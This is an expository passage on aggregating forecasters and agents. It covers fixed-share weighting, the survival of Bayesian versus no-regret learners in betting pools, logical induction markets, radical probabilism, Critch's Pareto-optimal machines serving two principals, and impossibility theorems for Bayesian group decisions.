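Between a split that never learns and one that never forgets, there is a method called fixed share. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, designed it for situations in which different experts are best at different times. After every round, the group updates its weights by Bayes' rule. Each member then gives up a fraction α of its new weight, which the group divides among the others. Koolen and de Rooij use a slightly simpler version that returns the surrendered weight in fixed starting proportions:

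new share = (1 − α) × (Bayesian posterior) + α × (starting share).

The formula for a common λ is almost identical, except that it ends with the *old* share, the one held just before the round. With α = 1/2, fixed share therefore gives Ada the same 0.679 after one head as half Kelly betting does. After that, earlier rounds count for less under fixed share. Ada ends with 0.492 after heads then tails and 0.651 after tails then heads, a much wider gap than between the 0.581 and 0.603 she gets with half Kelly betting.

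Fixed share is exactly Bayesian under the assumption that the right forecaster stays the same from one round to the next, except that with probability α it is redrawn from the group. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary mixture, and α = 1 resets the split completely each round. A single bettor can also use fixed share. In the $100 example, with α = 0.1, the winner bets $11.90 on the second flip, close to the Bayesian's $12.

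Fixed share helps when the odds change. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time for 50 flips and 10% of the time for the next 50, so Ada is right first and Ben afterwards. In a full-Kelly group, Ada builds such a large lead in the first half that Ben would need about 68 flips, on average, to catch up. The group's log loss over all 100 flips is about 28 nats worse than that of someone who knew when to switch from Ada to Ben. For fixed share with α = 1/99, Herbster and Warmuth's bound, as stated by Koolen and de Rooij, limits this gap to 7 nats. Half-Kelly betting also helps, though only incidentally, because Ada's lead stays smaller and Ben catches up after roughly 20 flips.

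Fixed share gives its best guarantee only if the designer knows in advance how often the best forecaster will change. Vovk avoids this requirement by also putting a prior on the switching rate α, so the group learns it as it goes. Koolen and de Rooij report that a version of this adds at most about half the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus one, to the log loss. The exact calculation takes time proportional to the square of the number of rounds, but a grid of well-chosen values of α does nearly as well with much less computation.

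## Handling members who learn badly or trade by rule

Fixed share changes how wealth moves between members, but not their forecasts. Members that learn from the flips can also update incorrectly. The pool applies Bayes' rule only to the members' shares of wealth, so the group is still Bayesian over their announced forecasts, and its log loss exceeds the best member's by at most the usual amount. But the group may no longer be Bayesian over the hypotheses within each member.

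### A member that counts evidence twice

In the nested group from earlier, A and B have equal wealth. A gives equal weight to two hypotheses, which put the probability of heads at 0.8 and 0.4, and B always puts it at 0.5. After a head, A's weights should move to 2/3 and 1/3. If A mistakenly counts the flip twice, it multiplies its original weights by the squares of the two probabilities, 0.64 and 0.16, and gets 0.8 and 0.2 after normalizing.

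| | A updates correctly | A counts the flip twice |
|---|---|---|
| A's share after the head | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| A's next forecast of heads | 0.667 | 0.72 |
| Next price of heads | 0.591 | 0.62 |
| A's share after a second head | 0.615 | 0.633 |
| A's share after a tail instead | 0.444 | 0.402 |

A's payout on the first flip depends on the forecast A announced beforehand, so the mistake doesn't affect it. On the second flip A bets too much on heads, so it wins more than it should if the coin lands heads and loses more than it should if the coin lands tails.

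The group passes the mixture test if the auditor has only A's announced forecasts, but fails if the auditor knows A's hypotheses, because the mixture over those hypotheses and B's gives 0.591 after a head. A's mistake also shows up in the order check. The group's prices imply a probability of 0.209 for heads then tails and 0.213 for tails then heads, but both would be 0.225 if A made no mistake.

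Forecasts alone don't always reveal double counting. Suppose a member starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. After h heads in n flips it should announce (h + 1)/(n + 2), the rule of succession. If it counts every flip twice, it announces (h + ½)/(n + 1). A Bayesian whose prior favours strongly biased coins would announce the same numbers.

Members can also count a prior twice when they learn from each other. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* imagines an artefact made by either humans or aliens, with prior odds of 3 to 1 for humans. A metallurgist's tests favour humans by 4 to 1, and an anthropologist's reading of the style favours aliens by 2 to 1. If the two judgements are independent, the combined odds are 3 × 4 × ½, or 6 to 1 for humans. But if the anthropologist starts from the same prior and reports the resulting odds, 3 to 2 for humans, a member who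 treats those odds as evidence and multiplies them in gets 18 to 1. Members who share evidence should therefore exchange likelihood ratios rather than probabilities.

If a designer can see a member's hypotheses, the simplest repair is to give each one its own account. Nested and flat groups have the same prices when everyone updates correctly, and with separate accounts the payouts adjust the weights on A's hypotheses, so A doesn't have to update them itself.

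### Regret and wealth

Easley and colleagues study which kinds of learner keep their wealth in the pool described earlier, where outcomes are independent and have fixed probabilities. Some members are Bayesians, who bet their current forecasts. Others use no-regret learning, a family of methods from computer science that assume nothing about how the outcomes arise.

A member's regret is its total log loss minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If 57 of 100 flips land heads, that strategy is a constant 57% forecast, which stakes 57% on heads every time. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks to zero.

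All members face the same benchmark, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log of wealth ratio, i to j = log of starting ratio + regret of j − regret of i.

This holds after any number of rounds, however the members choose their stakes. If a member has 3 nats more regret than a rival, its wealth relative to the rival's has fallen by a factor of e³, or about 20.

Even a member that knows the true probabilities has some regret, because chance makes the observed frequencies differ from them. Easley and colleagues show that its expected regret approaches (S − 1)/2 nats as the run lengthens, where S is the number of possible outcomes, so the limit for a coin is half a nat. They say a member "survives" if its wealth share stays above some fixed positive level and "vanishes" if it tends to zero. They prove that a member survives if and only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more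 than some constant.

Low regret is therefore not enough to protect a member's share of wealth. The rule of succession is a good learning method, and its regret grows only like half the logarithm of the number of rounds. But if it starts with the same wealth as a rival who knows that the coin is fair, its share typically falls to about 2% after 10,000 flips and 0.2% after a million. By the 10,000th flip its forecasts are usually within a percentage point of the truth, but it never recovers what it lost while learning. A member can thus have a small share even when its current forecasts are excellent.

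A Bayesian with a finite list of models that includes the truth survives. Its wealth is the average, weighted by its prior, of what it would have earned by betting according to each model alone. If it gave the true model a prior of one third, it always has at least a third as much wealth as a rival who started with the same amount and knew the truth, so its regret exceeds that rival's by at most ln 3, or 1.1 nats.

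Easley and colleagues simulate two such Bayesians betting on an event with a true probability of 0.7. One starts with equal weights on 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the other starts with equal weights on those three and 0.5. Both survive, and by the payout formula their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3, because the first gave the truth a prior of 1/3 and the second gave it 1/4. In a separate run, a Bayesian and a no-regret learner both consider 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the Bayesian drives out the no-regret learner.

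Bayesian and no-regret learners overlap. Easley and colleagues point out that exponential weights, a standard no-regret method, makes the same bets as a Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over all fixed strategies. For a coin, this is the rule of succession. A member's survival depends on how much it loses while it learns and whether it ever stops losing.

### Bayesians whose models narrowly miss the truth

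If a Bayesian member's list of models doesn't include the true one, its forecasts converge to those of the closest model on the list, just as a group's wealth flows to the closest member. From then on it loses about the same amount every round, so its regret grows in proportion to time. If the group includes a no-regret learner, the Bayesian's share of the wealth eventually shrinks toward zero.

In the simulation of this case, the event again had a true probability of 0.7. The Bayesian considered the candidate probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its rival considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 and used the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which bets on one candidate at a time and favours those that have done well or that it has seldom tried. They started with equal wealth and played a million rounds. In the last 500,000 rounds, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time. But in the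 first 10,000, the Bayesian held half the wealth about half the time.

The Bayesian lasted that long only because the UCB learner lost so much wealth while learning. The UCB learner kept going back to bets of 0.9 and 0.3, which on average lose 0.15 and 0.34 nats a round relative to betting the true value of 0.7. The Bayesian's bet of 0.8 loses only 0.028 nats a round, but against a member who bet 0.7 throughout, its relative wealth would still have halved about every 25 rounds.

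How long a Bayesian with a slightly wrong model keeps most of the wealth depends on the size of its error and on its rival. Let ε be the difference between the Bayesian's closest model and the truth. Easley and colleagues bound the time for which the Bayesian can expect to hold more than half the wealth. The bound grows like 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret, 1/ε³ against one with logarithmic regret, and 1/ε⁴ against one whose regret grows like the square root of time. The table applies their method to a true probability of 0.7 and gives averages.

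| Closest model | Loss per round (nats) | Rounds to halve against a rival who knows the truth | Rounds until the rule of succession catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0282 | 25 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 0.0064 | 108 | 360 |
| 0.71 | 0.00024 | 2,900 | 17,600 |

In the last row, a member who always says 0.71 typically has about 15 times the learner's wealth after 2,000 rounds. That lead is justified at that point, because the learner has lost more while finding the answer than the fixed member has lost by being slightly wrong.

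A Bayesian can also fail with the truth on its list. Easley and colleagues consider a "trembling hand" that slightly misweights old and new evidence in each round. With two models, one of them correct, the learner sets

new log-odds = (1 − η) × old log-odds + (1 + η) × evidence,

where η is equally likely to be a small positive or negative number of fixed size. The errors average zero, but they don't cancel. One error in each direction multiplies old evidence by (1 − η)(1 + η) = 1 − η², which is less than one, so old evidence fades. With errors of 10%, it typically loses half its weight in about 140 rounds. The beliefs never settle, and regret again grows in proportion to time. The practical damage depends on how similar the models are. A few hundred rounds of evidence are plenty to tell 0.7 from 0.5, but far too few to tell 0.7 from 0.69.

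### What a member's failure does to the price

These results describe what happens to individual members, and a member's ruin often means the group is working as intended. While the member who forecasts 0.71 holds most of the wealth, the price is off by about one percentage point. The price becomes more accurate when a better forecaster overtakes that member.

The group is a Bayesian with a finite list of models, one for each member. If all the members hold fixed beliefs and none is right, the group has the same weakness as a Bayesian with a near-miss prior, and its regret grows forever. A designer can guard against this by giving 1% of the starting wealth to a simple learner such as the rule of succession. By the log-loss bound, the group's total loss can then exceed the learner's by at most 4.6 nats. If the learner is useless, including it adds at most 0.01 nats to the group's loss.

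A later version of the paper by Easley and colleagues proposes a different safeguard for a single investor. The investor runs a Bayesian and a no-regret learner side by side, bets with the Bayesian, and switches permanently to the no-regret learner once the Bayesian has fallen far enough behind. The threshold for switching grows a little faster than the square root of time, which makes false alarms rare but also delays the switch. In the market where the Bayesian's closest model was 0.8, with the smallest allowed stake at 10%, the switch would come after about 560,000 of the million rounds. In a pool that started the rule of succession with 1% of the wealth, the rule would hold more than half after about 200 rounds.

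The same version also handles probabilities that change. After each Bayesian update in round t, the learner adds 1/t² to every model's weight and rescales. This is fixed share with a shrinking rate. The additions have a finite sum, so if the true probabilities stay the same, regret stays below a constant with high probability. If they shift among the listed models, regret grows only with the number of shifts times the logarithm of time. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.7 for 10,000 flips and then becomes 0.8. An ordinary Bayesian with those two models needs about 11,000 more flips, on average, to favor 0.8, while the modified one needs about 700. An operator can do the same with members' wealth by taking a small, shrinking levy and dividing it equally among them.

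### Traders that follow rules

A trader can be useful without forecasting whether a claim will pay. It might compare two claims that must pay the same amount, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a whole system of beliefs out of such traders.

Someone may be uncertain about a mathematical fact, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, although the axioms already settle it. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a coherent Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The reasoner has to compute the digit to learn it, and there is no new observation to condition on.

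Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true. The reasoner posts a price for each share every day, and these prices are its probabilities. A theorem-prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. A trader is a rule for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell each day, as a function of the prices so far.

A trader's order must be a continuous function of prices, so a tiny change in a price can't cause a jump in the order. Without this rule, a trader faced with a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or above, and no price would balance its orders. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

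Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so the system has to value a trader's holdings before they pay out. It values them under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the sentences proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some floor but rise without limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" trades at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on.

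A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the theorem-prover then shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

The logical induction criterion requires that no trader exploits the market if a computer can work out its daily rule in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. This weakens the usual ban on Dutch books, which would require the reasoner to know every logical fact that a bookmaker might know. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Each day it takes three steps:

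1. **Limit each trader's losses.** The algorithm gives a copy of each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any trade that could lose more than the copy has left. A copy that has lost its whole budget stops trading.
2. **Combine the traders into one firm.** The algorithm numbers all the eligible traders and admits one more each day. It multiplies the trades of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b). Trader 3 with a budget of $4 therefore counts for 1/128 and can cost the firm at most about 3 cents. The whole firm can never lose more than $2.
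3. **Set the prices.** The algorithm searches for prices at which the firm's combined order on day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences are true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

The firm's total gain therefore never reaches $1. If any single trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would bring the firm unlimited gains while all the others together could lose at most $2, so the firm would gain without limit, which the prices rule out.

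The budgets and the factors 2^(−k−b) play a role similar to starting wealth, but a trader's money only limits how large its orders can be, while a Kelly bettor's wealth determines the size of its bets. So no formula turns a trader's gains into a posterior probability that the trader is right, and a trader that only exploits price differences has no hypothesis that could be right. The mixture test can't apply, because the members have no distributions to average.

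The prices still have many of the properties we want beliefs to have. The price of every sentence converges, because a trader could otherwise profit without limit by buying at the low points and selling at the high ones. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. If a program can quickly generate a series of theorems that are slow to prove, the market eventually prices each one near $1 on the day it appears, perhaps long before the proof. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

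Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and for theories that can describe computer programs, there is no computable formula for how long the price of a provable sentence will take to approach $1.

### Why these prices don't come from conditioning

A logical inductor, a market that meets the criterion, has no rule for conditioning today's prices on new information. In the algorithm above, each day there are new theorems, a new trader and new orders, and the algorithm solves for the prices again. The prices on a given day may also be incoherent, with a sentence and its negation priced at amounts that don't sum to $1, so there may be no prior to condition.

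*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the way its algorithm updates is "not very transparent". It still recovers a form of conditioning, since conditioning a logical inductor's probabilities on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the theory with that sentence added. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require the original market's prices to match those conditional probabilities on the day the sentence is proved.

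*Radical Probabilism* argues that such changes can be rational. The name comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who accepted that beliefs should be coherent at any one time but denied that every change must come from conditioning on something learned with certainty. Demski's main argument starts from the fact, described earlier, that a diachronic Dutch book works only if the bookmaker knows the agent's update rule in advance. Someone who can't yet say what they would conclude from a surprising proof gives the bookmaker no rule to exploit.

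Demski thinks the main reason to change one's mind this way is having had longer to think. Beliefs must still settle down eventually, and today's probability must equal the expected value of tomorrow's. Beliefs should also be calibrated, so that if events priced at 80% happen 90% of the time, the prices rise. Demski notes that the calibration argument is weaker than a Dutch book, since a bookmaker who bets on miscalibration risks some money.

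Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee the first of these properties. If a coin is fair and two hypotheses with equal priors give heads 60% and 40%, the evidence between them is a random walk that keeps returning to balance. Each time it does, the next flip moves one hypothesis from 50% to 60%. This example requires the two hypotheses to fit the coin equally well, but richer priors can fail too. If a coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, the rule of succession's probability of heads swings between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever.

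### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the prior included too few hypotheses. Adding the hypothesis that each flip repeats the last one fixes the final example, and adding a 50% hypothesis fixes the example before it. *Radical Probabilism* gives this reply to an imaginary opponent and concedes that good priors often converge. It counters that a reasoner can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the reasoner. For example, two rock-paper-scissors players can't both predict each other perfectly.

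An unexplained change in a group's price may also come from evidence that the observer can't see, in which case the group could still be Bayesian. Demski describes a similar case, a perfectly Bayesian roommate who conditions on every sight and sound. You hear only some of the roommate's opinions, so they seem to shift without sufficient reason. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for departing from ordinary conditioning when we learn that something is true and, at the same time, change our views about what makes it true. A Bayesian would say that we have then learned more than the bare fact, and should condition on everything we learned.

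One can even describe almost any change in belief as conditioning. Bayes' rule prescribes a move from 50% to 80% for evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, so one can suppose that such evidence arrived. But the ratio is then calculated from the new belief instead of producing it, so the rule puts almost no constraint on how beliefs change. Nearly every group would pass this test, just as nearly every group passes the coherence test.

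The most serious reply is that a program updates by a predictable formula, so its designer still seems to need Bayes' rule. Demski answers that knowing a formula isn't the same as knowing its output before running it. This is right, but the protection then depends on the opponent's computing power. A bookmaker with a much faster computer could run the group's program ahead of time and foresee its updates. Accordingly, logical induction guarantees safety only against traders within its limit on computing time.

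When a group bets on coin flips or the weather, and its forecasts take seconds to compute, the dispute makes little difference and conditioning through the accounts works well. The dispute matters when members need days of computation to work out what their existing evidence supports. In that case, an auditor can't expect today's conditional prices to match next week's prices, but can still check that price changes are unpredictable. If a simple rule can use past prices to forecast which way the prices of open claims will move, a trader using that rule could make money from the group. The designer can then add a trader that follows the rule with a small budget, and its orders will tend to remove the pattern.

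## Groups that must act and want different things

The groups so far have only had to forecast. Many groups also have to act, and their members may want different things, as when two companies run a joint venture or a couple owns one household robot. Such a group has to decide how much weight to give each member's wishes as well as each member's beliefs. If the members want a plan that can't be improved for all of them at once, the same set of weights applies to both wishes and beliefs, and the weights change by Bayes' rule.

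### One robot with two owners

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, called principals, who jointly build a machine to act for them. Critch has in mind states that might share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build rival ones, but the mathematics applies to any two parties. Before the machine starts, the principals choose its policy, a rule that fixes what it will do after every possible history of observations and actions. Each principal has their own beliefs about how the world works and their own utility function. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would give both principals higher expected utility, with each principal's expected utility calculated from their own beliefs.

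Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob after seeing its colour. Neither cares about the colour, and each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake equally, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

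A robot that gives Alice and Bob fixed weights can't follow that policy. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem recommends such weights for a group whose members share the same beliefs. The robot will always split the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, give her everything if it is higher, and give Bob everything if it is lower. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 two options tie, but Critch and Russell check that no way of breaking the ties gives both principals 27.

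### How influence changes

Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the machine always chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B].

Here w_A is Alice's starting weight, and P_A(observations) is the probability she gave to everything the machine has observed, given the actions it took. E_A[U_A] is the utility she expects from the action under her updated beliefs. Bob's terms are defined the same way. The machine therefore judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and after each observation it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to the observation.

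In Critch's illustration, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Suppose the two start with equal weights. If the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so Alice has 82% of the total influence. If they don't appear, Bob has eight times Alice's influence. Two Kelly bettors who held these beliefs and started with equal wealth would end up with the same shares of the money.

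Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Critch, summarises the result as a requirement to favour whoever's beliefs were more accurate. The starting weights matter too, since an accurate principal who starts with 1% of the influence may still have little after several good forecasts. Equal weights have no meaning until the principals fix a scale for each utility function, because doubling all of Alice's utilities has the same effect as doubling her weight. The factor of 4.5 by which Alice gains on Bob doesn't depend on these scales.

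The proof has four steps:

1. The machine can choose at random between policies before it starts. The pairs of expected utilities that it can deliver to Alice and Bob therefore form a convex region, meaning that the region contains every point on the line between any two of its points.
2. A policy is Pareto optimal when its pair lies on the upper-right boundary of this region. Every such pair maximises w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility) for some weights that are not negative and sum to one.
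3. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on "Alice" with probability w_A. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the right one to maximise. Otherwise, both are Bob's. The weighted sum in step 2 is the expected utility of a single agent who can't see the coin.
4. That agent does best by updating on each observation and then maximising expected utility. Its posterior probability for "Alice" is proportional to w_A × P_A(observations), which gives the formula.

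The result extends to any number of principals, and they can join in any order, as in the nested betting groups described earlier.

The theorem assumes that both principals know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that they still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. They must agree on what the machine can do and observe. The machine remembers everything and runs for a fixed number of steps, and nobody can change the policy once the machine starts.

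Even then, the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto optimal too. The principals need another rule to choose the weights, such as the Nash bargaining that Garrabrant applied to possible selves. Critch points out that a principal might misreport their beliefs, or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal in order to get a larger weight. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn it before betting against him, and might give up some influence in return.

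### Whether members really bet their influence

Demski's essay *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* applies the theorem to a coalition that agrees on a joint policy for its own members instead of building a machine. The members' weights change exactly as Kelly bettors' wealth does, so Demski describes the members as Kelly betting their influence.

Demski finds this puzzling because he thinks the main sensible reason to bet this way is that one's utility is logarithmic in whatever is at stake. He grants that members' utility might be roughly logarithmic in influence under some assumptions about the world, but the theorem also covers small cases in which arguments from long chains of bets don't apply. Typically, a member's utility doesn't change continuously with its influence. In the cake example, Alice gets half the cake whether her weight is 0.4 or 0.6, and all of it once her weight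 passes 2/3. A selfish bettor would ignore bets too small to change the decision and care a great deal about those that could change it. Demski concludes that the members bet for the common good, because moving influence in this way keeps the coalition Pareto optimal. He adds that influence is more like an exchange rate than money, since members don't spend it to get things done.

A reader argued in the comments that self-interest is enough to explain the bets, and tested this by raising the value of half a cake. Before seeing the colour, Alice and Bob both prefer the all-or-nothing policy as long as half a cake is worth less than 27. After the robot sees a red cake, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and giving Alice everything scores 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot therefore switches to splitting the cake at exactly the value where Alice and Bob would stop wanting the bet. The influence Bob keeps after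 losing reflects how badly he was willing to be treated in a case he considered unlikely. The reply conceded the point.

In another comment's interpretation, the coalition lives through every possible future at once. A member's probabilities then describe how much it cares about each future, and betting moves the member's influence towards the futures it cares about most. This fits the formula, in which a member's probability and utility appear only as a product.

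The reader's explanation also shows that the comparison with Kelly betting has a limit. The weights follow Bayes' rule whatever the members want, but the resources they receive may not. Suppose Alice and Bob share the machine's working time, start with equal weights, and disagree about the Horsemen as before. If their utility for time has the constant relative risk aversion γ defined earlier, the best policy divides the time in the ratio of their weights raised to the power 1/γ.

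| γ | Alice's share of the time if the Horsemen appear | Alice's share if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 95% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 82% | 11% |
| 2 | 68% | 26% |

The shares of time equal the shares of influence only at γ = 1. An auditor therefore can't infer a member's influence from its budget without knowing how much the member values each extra unit.

### Why the group is not one ordinary Bayesian

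The imaginary agent in the proof is a Bayesian, but each of its hypotheses combines an account of how the world works with a view of what is worth pursuing. Critch calls the hidden coin a fiction and notes that many people think it is a mistake to mix "is" and "ought" in this way. He also suggests that a person with several such outlooks might experience the updating as discovering the answer to a moral question.

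An ordinary Bayesian decision-maker has one set of probabilities for the possible states of the world and a separate utility function for the outcomes. The cake robot can't be described this way. With equal starting weights, giving the whole cake to Alice instead of Bob adds 12 to the robot's weighted sum if the cake is red and subtracts 12 if it is green. For an ordinary Bayesian who doesn't care about colour, each number would be the same difference in utility multiplied by the probability of that colour, so the two numbers couldn't have opposite signs.

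A designer might try to get an ordinary Bayesian by averaging the members' beliefs, averaging their utilities, and maximising expected utility with the two averages, but this can overrule a unanimous group. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel, which either can call off. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If each is 90% sure that he will win, each expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight.

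Their average belief gives each man a 50% chance of winning. Their average utility is −2 whoever wins, and 0 if there is no duel. A group that uses these averages calls off the duel, although both members want it. Under a Pareto-optimal policy with equal weights, the duel has a value of 0.4, so it goes ahead.

Other ways of combining beliefs and utilities run into the same conflict. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, consider procedures that meet four conditions:

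- the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs
- its values depend only on the members' values
- it adopts any belief that all the members share
- its decisions are always Pareto optimal

They prove that the only such procedures are dictatorial, with one member's beliefs becoming the group's.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, reaches a similar result without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. The group must satisfy the standard axioms for a Bayesian decision-maker and respect its members' unanimous preferences. If the members' beliefs and utilities are varied enough, and the members agree at least somewhat, a group that follows every unanimous strict preference must take its beliefs or its utilities from a single member. If the group must also side with the members who have a preference when the rest are indifferent, it cannot meet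 all the requirements. Mongin notes exceptions when some members' beliefs or utilities are weighted combinations of the others'.

A group that respects unanimity scores outcome c in state s by the sum w_A P_A(s) U_A(c) + w_B P_B(s) U_B(c), while an ordinary Bayesian scores it by a single product, P(s) U(c). When the members differ in both beliefs and aims, the sum generally can't be written as a single product, so respecting unanimity conflicts with acting as an ordinary Bayesian.

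### When the conflict disappears

If the members share beliefs, the probabilities factor out of the sum. Every observation then multiplies all the weights by the same number, so their ratios never change. The group therefore maximises a fixed weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If the members share aims, the utilities factor out instead and leave w_A P_A(s) + w_B P_B(s). This is the mixture from the earlier sections, so a group of programs that all pursue the designer's goal and disagree only about facts can act as one ordinary Bayesian.

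When members share neither beliefs nor values, the designer has to drop some requirement on the group's choices. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues for dropping the requirement to follow every unanimous preference. He calls agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity" and gives the example of a poor, traditional country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love the old way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else. All vote for the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about its effects. Mongin concludes that the vote gives an outside funder no reason to build it.

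Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler turn this idea into a rule. If all members are indifferent between two options and agree on the probability of every outcome of each, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group follows this rule exactly when its beliefs are a weighted combination of its members' beliefs and its utilities are a weighted combination of its members' utilities. A group can therefore average beliefs and utilities separately, provided that it may overrule its members when their agreement rests on different beliefs.

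In the cake example, a robot that uses equal averages splits the cake every time, because half each is worth 20 on average and a whole cake for one person is worth 15. Alice and Bob each expected 27 from the bet, which is 7 more than they get from splitting, but those expectations can't both be right. If their utilities are on a common scale, splitting gives the pair a total of 40, while the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour.

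Two later papers propose tests for whether a particular unanimous preference should count. In *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014), it counts only if some single belief would justify it for everyone. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014), it counts only if everyone would prefer the change under each member's actual belief. The cake bet fails both tests because no single belief would lead both Alice and Bob to prefer it to half a cake. Alice would need the chance of red to be above 2/3, and Bob would need it to be below 1/3.

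The tests can give different results for ordinary insurance. Suppose a farmer with wealth of 100 and logarithmic utility would lose 50 to hail, and can buy full cover for 8 from an insurer who cares only about expected profit. The farmer puts the chance of hail at 20% and the insurer puts it at 10%. If both put it at 15%, both would still want the deal, so it passes the first test. It fails the second because, at the farmer's 20%, the insurer would lose 2 on average. A designer who wants members to share risks but not gamble on their disagreements would probably prefer the first test.

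Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. In another example, adapted from Mongin, 10% of the balls in an urn are white. Alice and Bob each draw one ball, see only their own, and put it back. They then state the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both say 10%. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, so anyone who hears both answers knows that both balls were white and the number is even. Yet any average of the two answers is still 10%. If Alice and Bob had heard each other's answers, both would have changed theirs to 100%. Members should therefore exchange information before the group averages their beliefs or settles bets between them.

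A group that averages beliefs with fixed weights also has trouble updating. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich 2021) characterises the rules that let a group maximise expected utility and also update by Bayes' rule. If the rule must be continuous and respect unanimity in a minimal sense, the group has to average its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically, as in a logarithmic pool. A group with betting accounts can instead average beliefs linearly, let wealth set the weights on them, and keep separate, fixed weights on its members' aims. A member who forecasts badly then loses influence over the forecasts but not over the goals. But a member may place losing bets to push the forecast, and so the decision, in the direction it wants.

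### Regret over bets that nobody named

A Pareto-optimal policy can take influence away from a group member who never knowingly made a bet. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) show how this happens with a simple agent that moves around a grid representing a frozen lake. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach one goal and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach another goal and believes the ice is slippery, so that each move goes astray with probability 0.2.

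When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for Principal 2's goal. Each success multiplied Principal 1's influence relative to Principal 2's by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes the ratio had risen about sixfold, and the agent turned towards Principal 1's goal. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed. Principal 1 had considered that impossible, so their influence fell to zero and could never recover.

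Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward by running 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path under that principal's own beliefs. Principal 2's expected reward stayed high until the agent changed direction, then dropped sharply. Principal 1's expected reward collapsed after the first slip. They acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell likewise expect contracts of this kind to help only if the parties keep to them after the implicit bets are settled.

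The policy is easy to defend to two companies whose lawyers have read the contract, because both chose it knowing how it would behave and both expected to gain. That defence is weak for a member who joined later or never realised which observations would count. Under the formula, any observation to which the principals gave different probabilities affects their influence, even if it has nothing to do with their aims, so someone who cares only about protecting a river can lose influence over the river by forecasting traffic badly.

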